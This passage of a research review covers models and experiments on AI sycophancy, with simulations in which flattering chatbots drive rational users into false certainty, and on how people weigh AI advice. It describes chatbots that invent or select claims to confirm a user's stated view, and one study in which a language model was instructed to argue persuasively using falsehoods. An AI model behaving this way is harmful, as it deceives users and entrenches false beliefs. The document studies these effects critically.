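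## Models of a rational user misled by an agreeable chatbot

Two models from 2026 show how far the beliefs of a user who updates correctly can drift when she misunderstands how the chatbot chooses its evidence. In both, she assumes that the choice doesn't depend on her views, but the chatbot chooses evidence to fit the opinion she has just expressed.

### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

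Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, start with a person trying to discover a rule. Based on some early evidence, she assigns a probability to each rule she can think of. She picks one, with a chance equal to the probability she gives it, tells the chatbot, and gets another example. An unbiased chatbot ignores her guess and gives an example that the real rule produced. As the examples accumulate, her beliefs concentrate on the real rule or, if she hasn't thought of it, on whichever candidate predicts the examples best. An agreeable chatbot instead gives an example that her guess would produce. She treats it as an example of the real rule and updates her beliefs as before.

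Suppose she is torn between "three even numbers" and "even numbers going up by two", and knows that all the numbers lie between 2 and 20. There are 1,000 ordered triples of even numbers in that range, and eight of them go up by two. If the chatbot picked at random from the triples that fit the real rule, it would give 8-10-12 one time in eight under the narrow rule and one time in 1,000 under the broad one. She assumes it does, so when she reads 8-10-12, she multiplies her odds on the narrow rule by 125. But if the chatbot gave her 8-10-12 because she had guessed "going up by two", it would have done so whichever rule was real, and her odds should not have changed.

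On average, however, her beliefs don't move. Write p(h) for her probability for rule h before the reply, and p(d|h) for the chance that rule h produces example d. Averaging her new belief over the guesses she might make, h*, and the examples she might get gives

Σ_d [p(d|h) p(h) / Σ_h′ p(d|h′) p(h′)] × Σ_h* p(d|h*) p(h*) = Σ_d p(d|h) p(h) = p(h)

The fraction is Bayes' rule. The sum after it is the probability that the agreeable chatbot gives example d. This sum equals the fraction's denominator because the user guesses each rule with probability equal to her belief in it, so the two cancel, as the 44s and 56s did for Nadia.

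Individual users can become much more certain while the average belief stays the same. Suppose 100 users each give rule A a 60% chance and rule B a 40% chance. About 60 of them name A, receive a stream of examples of A, and become almost certain of it. The other 40 become almost certain of B. The average belief in A is still about 60%, so the group has learned nothing. If B is the real rule, about 60 users are now almost certain of the wrong one.

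The cancellation depends on users naming rules in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 users instead named the rule they thought more likely, they would all end up certain of A.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a modified version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to test. They mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers going up by two". These always fitted the hidden rule too, because it was just "increasing numbers".

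In the new version, the rule was "all three numbers must be even", and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the triples. Over three rounds, participants saw a triple, stated a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their rule was to be correct. Batista and Griffiths assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot. One gave triples that confirmed the participant's stated rule, and another gave triples that broke it. A third drew on a fixed list of random even numbers. The fourth had instructions to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically, and the fifth, the default, had no instructions about how to choose triples.

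Of the participants who saw random triples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% for disconfirming triples, 11.8% for the enthusiastic chatbot, 8.4% for confirming triples, and 5.9% for the default chatbot. Random triples may have helped more than disconfirming ones because a triple that refutes one wrong rule can fit another. For example, 2-8-14 refutes "going up by two" but not "going up in equal steps".

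Between the first round and the third, confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming triples and by 5.4 points with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming triples and by 56.8 points with random ones. Most of the gap between the default and random groups comes from the fall in the random group. Participants began far too sure of their first guess, and the default chatbot mainly failed to correct them. The ratings don't strictly track belief in a single rule over time, since a participant who changed her mind was rating a different rule in the third round.

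In the random group, 16.1% gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, so frustrated people may have left. Dropout can't explain the main result, because the random group's rate of finding the rule would still be about 25% even if 16% of the group had also left without stating a final rule and none of them would have found it.

Other comparisons are weaker. The confirming and disconfirming groups' discovery rates did not differ reliably. Batista and Griffiths call the default and confirming chatbots statistically equivalent in discovery, but their margin of 11.9 percentage points either way was larger than the disconfirming group's 8.2-point lead over the default group. The task is also artificial. It took about five minutes, participants had little at stake, and almost any source of varied examples would have shown them that their guesses were too narrow.

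The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot. Wason's participants misled themselves by choosing their own confirming examples, so people doing the new task alone might have done as badly as those with the default chatbot. The result shows that the default chatbot was much worse than an unbiased source of examples, but not whether it was worse than having no chatbot.

### A loop of opinions and replies

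The second model comes from Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain press reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long chats. Their simulated user is unsure about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round of the chat has four steps:

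1. The user voices an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with the probability she gives each.
2. The chatbot privately looks up some facts that bear on the question.
3. It reports one fact. An impartial reply picks a fact at random and states it truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim will most increase her belief in the opinion she voiced, whether or not the claim is true.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the reply was impartial.

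The chatbot replies sycophantically with probability π, the sycophancy rate, and otherwise impartially. It has no view that it wants her to adopt.

In the simulations, the user starts out 50% confident that the claim is true, the chatbot looks up two facts per round, and each fact points towards the truth 60% of the time. Suppose vaccines are safe, but the user happens to say that she has doubts about the flu shot. The chatbot finds a new study showing no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot would report one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports the reaction, or falsely says that the study found a link. The user assumes that the chatbot picked a fact at random, and a fact pointing towards danger would be 1.5 times as likely if vaccines were dangerous (60% against 40%). Her odds that vaccines are dangerous therefore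 rise from even to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%.

That makes her more likely to voice the same doubt in the next round. If she does, and the reply is again sycophantic, she goes to 69%. If she says "safe" instead, a sycophantic reply takes her back to 50%.

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as the user becoming at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any time within 100 rounds. At these settings, that takes 12 more replies pointing to "dangerous" than to "safe". They simulated 10,000 chats at each sycophancy rate π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. Their probability can't exceed about 0.8%, because the chance of ever reaching that 12-reply lead is (2/3)^12. The rate was clearly higher even at π = 0.1 and rose to one-half at π = 1, where the chatbot transmits no information and the user becomes sure of whichever side she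 leans towards early on. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the simulation with 50 rounds and found a rate of 44.5% at π = 0.8.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes random claims instead of flattering ones, because false claims alone would do some damage. This chatbot caused fewer spirals than the flattering one at every rate above zero. The difference comes from a feedback loop in which the flattering chatbot's replies depend on the user's belief and then strengthen it.

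### What the trajectory tests would find

A researcher who saw only this user's beliefs would probably call her entrenched, as with Nadia, whose assistant agreed nine times out of ten. If the chatbot always flatters, a user at 60% for "dangerous" has a 60% chance of voicing "dangerous" and rising to about 69%, and a 40% chance of voicing "safe" and falling to 50%. Her expected belief after the conversation is 61.5%, which is above her starting 60%, so the Martingale Score is positive.

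The user's movement is also far too small. Over a long chat with this chatbot, users go from 50% to near certainty one way or the other. This is an uncertainty reduction of 0.25, but the average movement is only about 0.07. Augenblick and Rabin found the same combination of too little movement and too much certainty for confirmation bias, so a researcher could mistake a perfect Bayesian using a flattering chatbot for a biased person using an honest one. The researcher would need belief reports from during the chat to see this pattern, because the movement test can't detect bias in a single change from 50%.

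Batista and Griffiths' users would pass both tests however often they reported their beliefs. In the vaccine example, their chatbot would draw a fact as if the user's opinion were true, rather than always supply one that suits it, so the fact would agree with her 60% of the time. When she is 60% confident in "dangerous", the chance of a fact pointing that way is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. She expects exactly that chance, so her belief shows no drift or excess movement. Yet half of these users also end up certain of a falsehood.

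A researcher who could read the chats would detect this, because the opinion the user voices predicts how her belief changes next. From 60%, her belief averages 61.5% after she says "dangerous" and 57.7% after she says "safe". With an impartial chatbot, her stated opinion would not predict the change. Adding the correct answer to the end of each trajectory would also reveal the problem. Half the users would then have to reverse completely, and the average movement would be 0.75 against an uncertainty reduction of 0.25. But this requires questions with known answers, and for those researchers can simply check calibration.

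### A chatbot limited to true facts

Chandra and colleagues use the model to test two remedies. The first bars the chatbot from inventing anything, so when it is sycophantic it can only pick the true fact that best supports the user's opinion. They liken this to an assistant that looks up and cites its sources but still aims to please. Spirals became less common, but sycophancy still raised their rate significantly, even at π = 0.1.

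How well a ban on falsehoods works depends heavily on the number of facts the chatbot can choose from each round, which was set to two for convenience. With two facts, both point to the truth 36% of the time, which leaves the chatbot nothing to support a false opinion. With five, this happens only 8% of the time. If the chatbot flatters whenever it can and the chat is long enough, about 15% of users reach 99% certainty of the falsehood with two facts, and about 40% do with five. A real assistant can draw on thousands of facts about vaccines, so for a trusting user the ban may help much less than the simulation suggests.

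The 2-4-6 experiment supports the same point with real people. Its confirming chatbot had instructions to give only triples that fit the actual rule, and just 8.4% of the people who used it found that rule.

### A warned user

The second remedy is to warn the user that the chatbot may flatter her. This informed user knows how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she revises her beliefs about the rate and about vaccines together. If the replies agree with her suspiciously often, she infers a high rate and gives them less weight.

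This greatly reduced spirals. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, informed users still spiralled significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5, but their rate of spiralling declined from π = 0.6 upwards, where flattery is easy to spot. Informed users were more likely to spiral with a chatbot restricted to true facts than with one that could invent them, probably because flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot only selects among true facts. In Konigsberg's version, where the chatbot could invent facts, fewer than 0.2% of informed users spiralled at any sycophancy rate.

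The informed user's risk has to be small. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and understands her source will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most one time in 99, because her beliefs must match the facts on average. This limit applies to the informed user when her risk is averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale, since even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. This is a fair argument for caring about rare spirals, but it doesn't show that a warned and rational user would be overconfident in general.

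The drawback of the warning is that she learns little. When π is high, she rightly ignores most of what she reads and her belief stays near 50%, although an honest chatbot would have taught her the answer.

Real people may not respond to a warning like this. Chandra and colleagues note that some users kept spiralling after they began to suspect flattery, and that in several studies some people who noticed the flattery accepted or even welcomed it. By contrast, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) proposes a model in which users expect a typical amount of flattery and discount it without being warned.

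### The user's reasoning or the evidence she gets

Chandra and colleagues conclude that delusional spirals should not be blamed on lazy or irrational thinking, since an ideal Bayesian is vulnerable too. For the trusting user, this conclusion depends on what an ideal Bayesian may assume. She assigns flattery a probability of exactly zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise, so she can't come to suspect it however often the chatbot agrees with her.

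The user can see overwhelming evidence against her assumption that the chatbot is impartial. In this model, an impartial chatbot supports her opinion at most 60% of the time, so it would agree 20 times in a row less than once in 27,000 attempts. A chatbot with π = 1 agrees every time. Subjective Bayesians have to accept the assumption she starts with, but most other people would fault her for keeping it after 20 agreements in a row.

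In the model, long chats with heavy flattery produce the worst spirals into delusion, but they also give a user the most opportunity to notice the flattery. A person who asks one question and gets one slanted answer has no such opportunity, so the fault lies in the evidence she was given. Rational updating can therefore produce delusion, but delusion is common only if users never consider that the chatbot might be flattering them.

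Errors can persist even when a user understands the source correctly. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study a Bayesian whose model is correct but whose current beliefs determine what data she collects. They prove that she generally fails to learn the truth, and that if her initial beliefs are concentrated near certain wrong answers, they will probably stay there. A user whose questions always follow from what she already believes could likewise fail to learn the truth, even from a perfectly honest assistant.

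### How much depends on the assumptions

The sycophancy rate, π, matters most. Chandra and colleagues say that π is roughly 50% to 70% for real chatbots, citing SycEval, a 2025 test of models on medical and mathematical questions. Batista and Griffiths report that SycEval counted 58.2% of cases as sycophantic, but that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise SycEval for counting every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the change was justified. Since the modelled chatbot's sycophantic replies disregard the truth, 14.7% seems closer to π, though neither figure measures how often an assistant flatters users in ordinary conversation.

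The result depends on π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic. At π = 0.6, about 36% of trusting users eventually reach 99% certainty of the falsehood, but at π = 0.15 only about 6% do. A user who is already certain of the falsehood gets support for it from every sycophantic reply and from 40% of the impartial ones, so most replies support it only if π is above one-sixth. Below that, users come to believe the truth if the chat goes on long enough, and the count of catastrophic spirals includes users who reached 99% certainty of the falsehood and later recovered.

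Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight newer models in ten-turn conversations with simulated users who pressed for agreement. The share of conversations with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the share for GPT-6 Astra from 27% to 3%. These are shares of conversations designed to provoke flattery, so they can't be read as values of π. Users who came to harm may have encountered much more sycophancy. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 such users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* and, according to Konigsberg's summary, found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages.

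The rate of sycophancy also changes during a chat. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, 94% of the failures that the judging model cited came after the first reply. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes a model by Paul Gallacher in which sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) gives evidence that the user and the chatbot influence each other. In chats where users developed delusions, a statistical model with influence in both directions fitted much better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user.

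The simulated user never learns anything outside the chat. If she could, but was already convinced and got only sycophantic replies, she would need more than five honest facts of the model's usual, weak strength for each reply before she started to recover. Strong evidence would help much more. A reference work that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds by 19, which cancels about seven flattering replies. Because every fact in the model is weak, it describes questions that are hard to settle better than ones a user can settle with a single search. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) lets the chatbot's replies depend partly on evidence from the internet, and it also finds a critical threshold beyond which flattery amplifies the user's first view.

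The way users check answers can also affect how the chatbot behaves. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to look reliable and users who are more likely to check answers that surprise them. Users check answers close to their existing views less often, so the chatbot can become more likely to give such answers even if nobody rewards agreement. If users checked every answer equally often, the chatbot would exaggerate instead.

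Other people could correct the user or be misled by her. Konigsberg adds a friend who talks to the user after the chat and takes what she says at face value. After a chat with a fully sycophantic chatbot, the friend's average belief in the truth is 11 points lower than it would have been if the chatbot had been impartial. Informed users pass on 85% to 95% as much of this effect as trusting ones, which Konigsberg reads as a hidden bias in their moderate views. A simpler explanation is that both groups average about 50% at high sycophancy rates, so they move the average friend by about the same amount. Trusting users are split between certainty of the truth and certainty of the falsehood, while informed users stay near 50%. Friends of informed users therefore mostly miss out on what an honest chatbot would have taught the user, but they don't pick up a delusion from her.

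Ghosh and colleagues model a network of people who influence one another while each uses a chatbot. Without intervention, the network stays stuck in a false belief, but a few well-connected "teachers" who move steadily towards the truth can lead the others to abandon it. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the teachers ignore everyone else's opinion and that the others conform strongly, so the recovery is partly built into the model.

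Finally, the question in the model has only two answers, so the chatbot can please the user only by pushing her towards one extreme or the other. It can't tell her that she is partly right, or validate a worry about vaccines and then explain how rare severe reactions are. Batista and Griffiths' derivation allows any number of hypotheses, but their chatbot also never deliberately offers an example that challenges the user's guess.

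## Experiments on how people weigh advice from an AI

To find out how real people weigh advice, psychologists and economists ask them a question, show them some advice, and ask again. Simulations can't show this, because the modeller chooses how the simulated user updates her beliefs. The advice can change what people believe about the question, such as whether Lake Baikal holds more water than the Great Lakes, and what they believe about the AI, such as how often it is right. These beliefs are connected, because advice deserves more weight when it comes from a better source, but people can update one well and the other badly.

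### The judge-advisor design

Most of these experiments use some version of the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. A participant, the "judge", answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. The usual measure is the share of the distance to the advice that she moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

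Suppose Nadia guesses that Lake Baikal is 1,000 metres deep at its deepest point. The assistant says 1,600 metres, and she changes her answer to 1,200. Her weight of advice is 200/600, or 33%.

As with the pathologists' tumour estimates, she should move halfway to the assistant's answer if the two answers are equally good and their errors are unrelated. If the assistant's errors are still unrelated to hers but typically half as large, she minimises her expected squared error by giving its answer a weight of 2²/(2² + 1²), or 80%. If she gave it a weight of only 33%, she would be anchored on her first view in both cases, provided she had reason to know how good the assistant was.

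Studies with human advisors mostly find this kind of anchoring. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) summarises them as showing that people tend to give advice too little weight relative to their own first opinion.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, trace the disagreement to two well-known papers. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation, which seems to occur when the task looks objective or the algorithm is clearly competent.

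Much of this dispute is about whether people prefer algorithms to humans. That preference doesn't show whether they use advice from either well, since someone can trust an algorithm more than a person and still give its advice too little weight. The source of the advice may also matter less than the dispute suggests. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed four tasks from a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, who gave people identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People changed their answers in much the same way under both labels.

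The weight of advice was designed for quantities like depths and dates, and it works poorly for probabilities. Suppose an assistant that is right 80% of the time says a claim is true, and this is treated as advice to believe the claim with 100% confidence. A perfect Bayesian who starts at 10% moves to 31%, which is 23% of the way to 100%. One who starts at 40% moves 55% of the way, and one who starts at 90% moves 73% of the way. All three respond correctly to the assistant's accuracy, so the differences in their weights of advice don't show that any of them is biased.

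### Guessing ages from photographs

Kovach and colleagues showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then received advice from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 usable pairs of estimates from before and after the advice. The AI was an older image-recognition model that classified 76% of these faces correctly. Participants earned more, on average, by reporting their true beliefs.

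People who were already nearly certain hardly changed their answers when the AI agreed with them, but changed them a lot on average when it contradicted them. People who were unsure changed their answers only a little when the AI contradicted them.

Bayes' rule predicts nearly the reverse of the last two patterns. The AI said "over" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's, "over" should therefore multiply the odds that a person is over 21 by 2.75, and "under" should divide them by 4. The last column of the table applies those factors to the average starting belief, or to the middle of the range.

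| First belief in "over 21" | AI's recommendation | Average change | Change by Bayes' rule, if errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% (average 2.5%) | over | +29 points | about +4 |
| 40–50% | over | +8 points | about +24 |
| 50–60% | under | −8 points | about −32 |
| 90–100% (average 97.6%) | under | −20 points | about −7 |

An unsure person should rely heavily on a source that is right three times in four, and the unsure participants barely used it. A person who is justifiably 97.6% sure has strong evidence of her own and should mostly keep her view. But many participants probably didn't have good enough evidence to be that sure, since their first answers were on the correct side of 50% for only 62% of the faces. Some may have set the slider to 0 or 100 when they meant only "probably not" or "probably". If so, the large moves away from the extremes were a late correction of overconfidence.

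The same pattern would give these participants a negative Martingale Score, the opposite of entrenchment. People who started near zero either stayed there or rose by 29 points, so their average rose, while people who started near 100% went down. As with the users who started out 80% sure of claims that were true only 60% of the time, a regression can't distinguish overreaction to the AI from sensible correction of a poor initial estimate.

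The AI's advice helped participants, but much less than it could have. Their final answers were on the correct side for 66% of the faces, up from 62%, and the AI alone did better than 91% of participants did with its advice. Participants kept exactly the same answer in 78.6% of cases. When they changed it, they moved towards the recommendation about nine times in ten, so the changes weren't just noise.

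### Three rules that might describe them

Kovach and colleagues fitted three rules to the data. The first is a distorted version of Bayes' rule that raises the prior odds and the strength of the evidence to powers and allows a general lean towards "over" or "under". The models of base-rate neglect and underreaction use powers in the same way. The best-fitting powers were 0.78 for the prior and 0.51 for the AI's recommendation. Both would be 1 in Bayes' rule, so under this rule people gave too little weight to both, especially the AI's recommendation.

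The second, called the Contraction Rule, is the weight-of-advice formula with a fixed weight. After "over", the participant moves 30% of the way from her belief towards 85%. After "under", she moves 23% of the way towards 14%.

In the third, weighted inertial updating, the participant takes the recommendation as a claim about which side of 50% her estimate should be on. If it is already on that side, she keeps it. Otherwise she moves it part of the way to 50%, and 56% of the way fit the data best. Someone at 10% who reads "over" goes to about 32%, and someone at 40% goes to about 46%. Under this rule, an estimate never crosses 50%, so the AI can make the participant less sure but can't change which answer she thinks is more likely.

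The distorted Bayes' rule, which has three adjustable numbers, captured 42% of the predictable variation in average beliefs. The Contraction Rule, which has four, and the inertial rule, which has only one, each captured about 91%.

No single rule fits everyone. Kovach and colleagues also tried a version of the inertial rule in which people can interpret "more likely over 21" differently, for example as a probability of at least 60%. Comparing this version with the distorted Bayes' rule, they estimate that about two-thirds of participants followed the inertial rule and one-third the Bayesian one. These shares include the 32 people (8.5%) who never changed an answer, which is consistent with any of the rules if a person gives the AI no weight.

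An average rise of 29 points could therefore mean that everyone rose by 29, or that a third of the people rose by almost 90 and the rest ignored the AI. These two cases call for different remedies, and we can distinguish them only by looking at individual trajectories.

### Why Bayes' rule gives no single answer

The last column of the table assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each participant knew how likely the AI was to say "over" for an adult and for a minor, given what she had already seen in the photograph. She would need those probabilities to apply Bayes' rule, but nobody told her what they were, and it is hard to see how anyone could have.

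Suppose a participant is 60% sure that a man is over 21 because he has a beard, and the AI then says "over". If the AI's errors are unrelated to hers, she should become 80% sure. But if the AI also relies on the beard, and would have said "over" for any bearded face, its answer adds no information and she should stay at 60%. Kovach and colleagues point out that if nothing is assumed about how the person's evidence relates to the AI's, a Bayesian could move from any belief strictly between 0 and 100% to any other, but could not move away from exactly 0 or exactly 100%. Participants often did move away from these extremes, although this is weak evidence that they violated Bayes' rule if people who set the slider to 0 only meant "very unlikely".

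Half the participants knew nothing about the AI's reliability. The other half learned that it was right about 76% of the time overall, 83% of the time for people over 21 and 70% for those under 21. This information made almost no difference to how participants updated, perhaps partly because the uninformed group guessed the AI's reliability well. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, the two groups gave average answers of 67% and 68%.

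So people did not ignore the AI mainly because they thought it was bad, though their opinion of it mattered somewhat. Under the personal version of the inertial rule, participants who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher gave it about 3 points more weight, while those who were 10 points more confident in their own first answers gave it about 3 points less.

The evidence of irrationality is stronger for the group than for any individual, because the AI was more accurate than nearly all the participants, and most of those who were unsure still made little use of it. The evidence does not justify calling any one participant irrational.

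### Radiologists and shared evidence

Professionals make similar mistakes with more precise advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists received an AI's predictions for X-rays, such as the probability of pneumonia. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but additional information about the case did.

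Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image.

These errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, then notices a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, taking her to 50%. The AI flags the patient because of the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If she counts the flag as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, she goes to 80%. If she also gives it too little weight and multiplies the odds by only two, she ends up at 67%, which is closer to the correct 50%. But when the AI has noticed something she missed, giving its flag too little weight makes her estimate less accurate.

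An average weight of advice would not reveal these errors, since it could look about right even if people gave the advice too much weight in one kind of case and too little in the other. These errors also mean that urging people to trust a good AI more could backfire when they and the AI are looking at the same thing. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless the errors can be corrected, it is best to give most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

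The problem probably applies to chatbots too. If Nadia has read an encyclopedia article and the assistant learned the answer from the same article, their agreement is weaker evidence for the answer than it seems.

### Answering before or after the AI

In the face experiment, everyone answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the experiment could detect anchoring on people's own first answers but not on the AI's. A test for anchoring on the AI's answer has to show it to some people before they have formed their own. Seeing the AI's answer first is more common with a chatbot, since people rarely write down a guess before they ask.

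*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's findings to 19 veterinary radiologists. The findings were either on the screen from the start or shown only after the radiologist had recorded a provisional reading. Radiologists who recorded a reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

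The order shouldn't matter if people end up weighing the same X-ray and AI output. The difference suggests that at least one arrangement distorted people's judgment, but it doesn't show which. People may have been anchored on the AI's findings when they saw those first, or on their own when they answered first. Since the group that answered first resisted good advice as well as bad, asking for a first answer is not a simple fix for overreliance. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only 19 participants, all from one profession.

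Asking people for a probability before the chat is the natural way to get a baseline for measuring belief change, but it may also make them more stubborn. A researcher who asks everyone could therefore underestimate how strongly an assistant's first answer sways people who were never asked. One remedy is to ask only a random half of participants beforehand and compare the two halves' final answers.

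Even a large effect of order would not show that people keep believing an AI's answer after they have lost the reason to believe it, as Nadia did when the assistant withdrew its claim about Baikal. Testing that requires an experiment in which the AI retracts what it said.

### Learning how reliable the AI is

People can learn about an AI from its answers alone. Suppose Nadia thinks an assistant is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. It then contradicts a claim she is 95% sure of. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the claim should fall only to 89%, while her confidence that the assistant is good should fall from 50% to 22%.

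It is easier to learn how accurate an AI is when someone reveals the correct answers. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI do it, and then saw whether the AI was right. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. After each round, participants gave the probability that the AI would be right next time, so the study measured their beliefs about the AI rather than about grammar or travel.

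To calculate how much a Bayesian would change their estimate of the AI's accuracy, the researchers had to know how firmly each participant held their starting estimate. They asked each participant to imagine that the AI's next answer was right, and then that it was wrong, and to say how accurate they would think the AI was in each case. Suppose a participant starts at 60% and expects to move to 68% after a right answer and 48% after a wrong one. She is acting as if she had already seen four answers, 2.4 of them right. Each new answer should count as one more, so her estimate should change less as she sees more answers.

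People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as this benchmark implied. Regressing the actual changes on the Bayesian ones gave a slope of 0.52 when the researchers used only the most coherent sets of hypothetical answers, and 0.47 with looser criteria. Since the benchmark comes from the participants' own predictions, this means they learned about half as fast as they had said they would. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because the hypothetical answers are bound to contain errors, which tend to lower the slope.

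People who are slow to learn how reliable an AI is can trust it too much or too little. Someone who expects the grammar checker to be right 70% of the time, and revises that estimate slowly, will trust it too much for a long time. Someone who expects little of the image tool will keep underusing it.

Confidence in the AI also carried over from one task to the next. A person who ended one task 10 points more confident started the next about 3 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues count this as a failure of rationality because they think a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, since the participants were using what looked like a single assistant, and an assistant that is good at one task is often good at another. Some carry-over is therefore reasonable, and we can't conclude that 3 points is too much without knowing how strongly an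 AI's abilities on different tasks are correlated.

### Reports that don't move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that 67.3% of reports did not change at all after feedback, and 76.4% changed by less than five points. Among the reports that did move, the slope was 0.95, close to the Bayesian step. The average slope of one-half in the same data therefore seems to reflect a mix of unchanged reports and nearly Bayesian updates, rather than people usually taking half-sized steps.

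Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people are good Bayesians whenever they update, because selecting the reports that changed also selects the larger changes. For example, someone who should move 5 points after every answer might instead move 15 points after every third answer and otherwise leave the slider alone. Her average change per answer would be exactly right, but if we looked only at the times she moved, she would seem to overreact threefold.

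People were more likely to move the slider when the result was further from what they expected, and they moved it in the direction of the result. Participants who never moved the slider in 30 rounds were off by about 30 points, on average, at both the start and the end of a task, so not all the unchanged reports came from people who already had the right opinion. The other participants also started about 30 points off but ended 21 points off.

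It is still unclear why people leave the slider unmoved. They may have learned nothing, shifted by two points and not thought it worth reporting, or been tired of the question. Most reports in the face experiment were also unchanged (78.6%), although there the AI often agreed with the participant, which gave her little reason to move. Researchers who repeatedly ask users for probabilities should expect most of them to leave their answers unchanged most of the time, and should report how many moved as well as how far.

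### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

How much people infer from a track record also depends on whose record they think it is. Herold and colleagues showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures. Some thought the sequences came from an AI predicting share prices, others from a human predicting them, and others from dice rolls that counted as successes if they beat an unknown threshold. For each sequence, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success.

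People were more likely to count on success after a mostly successful sequence than after a mostly unsuccessful one, by 56 percentage points with the AI, 61 with the human and 30 with the dice. The difference between the AI and the human was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of ranks, so it may be small or absent. Streaks at the end of a sequence had similar effects for the AI and the human, while people who thought they were watching dice tended to expect a reversal.

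Herold and colleagues say that people saw the AI as "quasi-human". The dice are more useful for judging rationality, because the threshold stayed the same throughout a sequence and earlier rolls were therefore evidence about the next one. If every threshold from one to six was equally likely, six successes in eight rolls imply about a 70% chance of another. A run of correct guesses about the next day's share price is a notoriously poor guide to the next guess. People still drew stronger conclusions from those runs than from the dice, though the runs probably justified them less. The experiment offers little sign that people treat an AI's record less sensibly than a human's. It can't show how sure anyone was, because the answers were yes or no.

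### Trust with and without feedback

Outside the laboratory, nobody usually tells users whether the assistant was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much this lack of feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again. In most conditions the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using falsehoods if necessary.

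The first four conversations established the advisor's track record. A "helpful" advisor always argued for the correct answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one argued for each in half of the conversations. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the AI's answer in that conversation.

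| Experiment | The fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one they were unsure about | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
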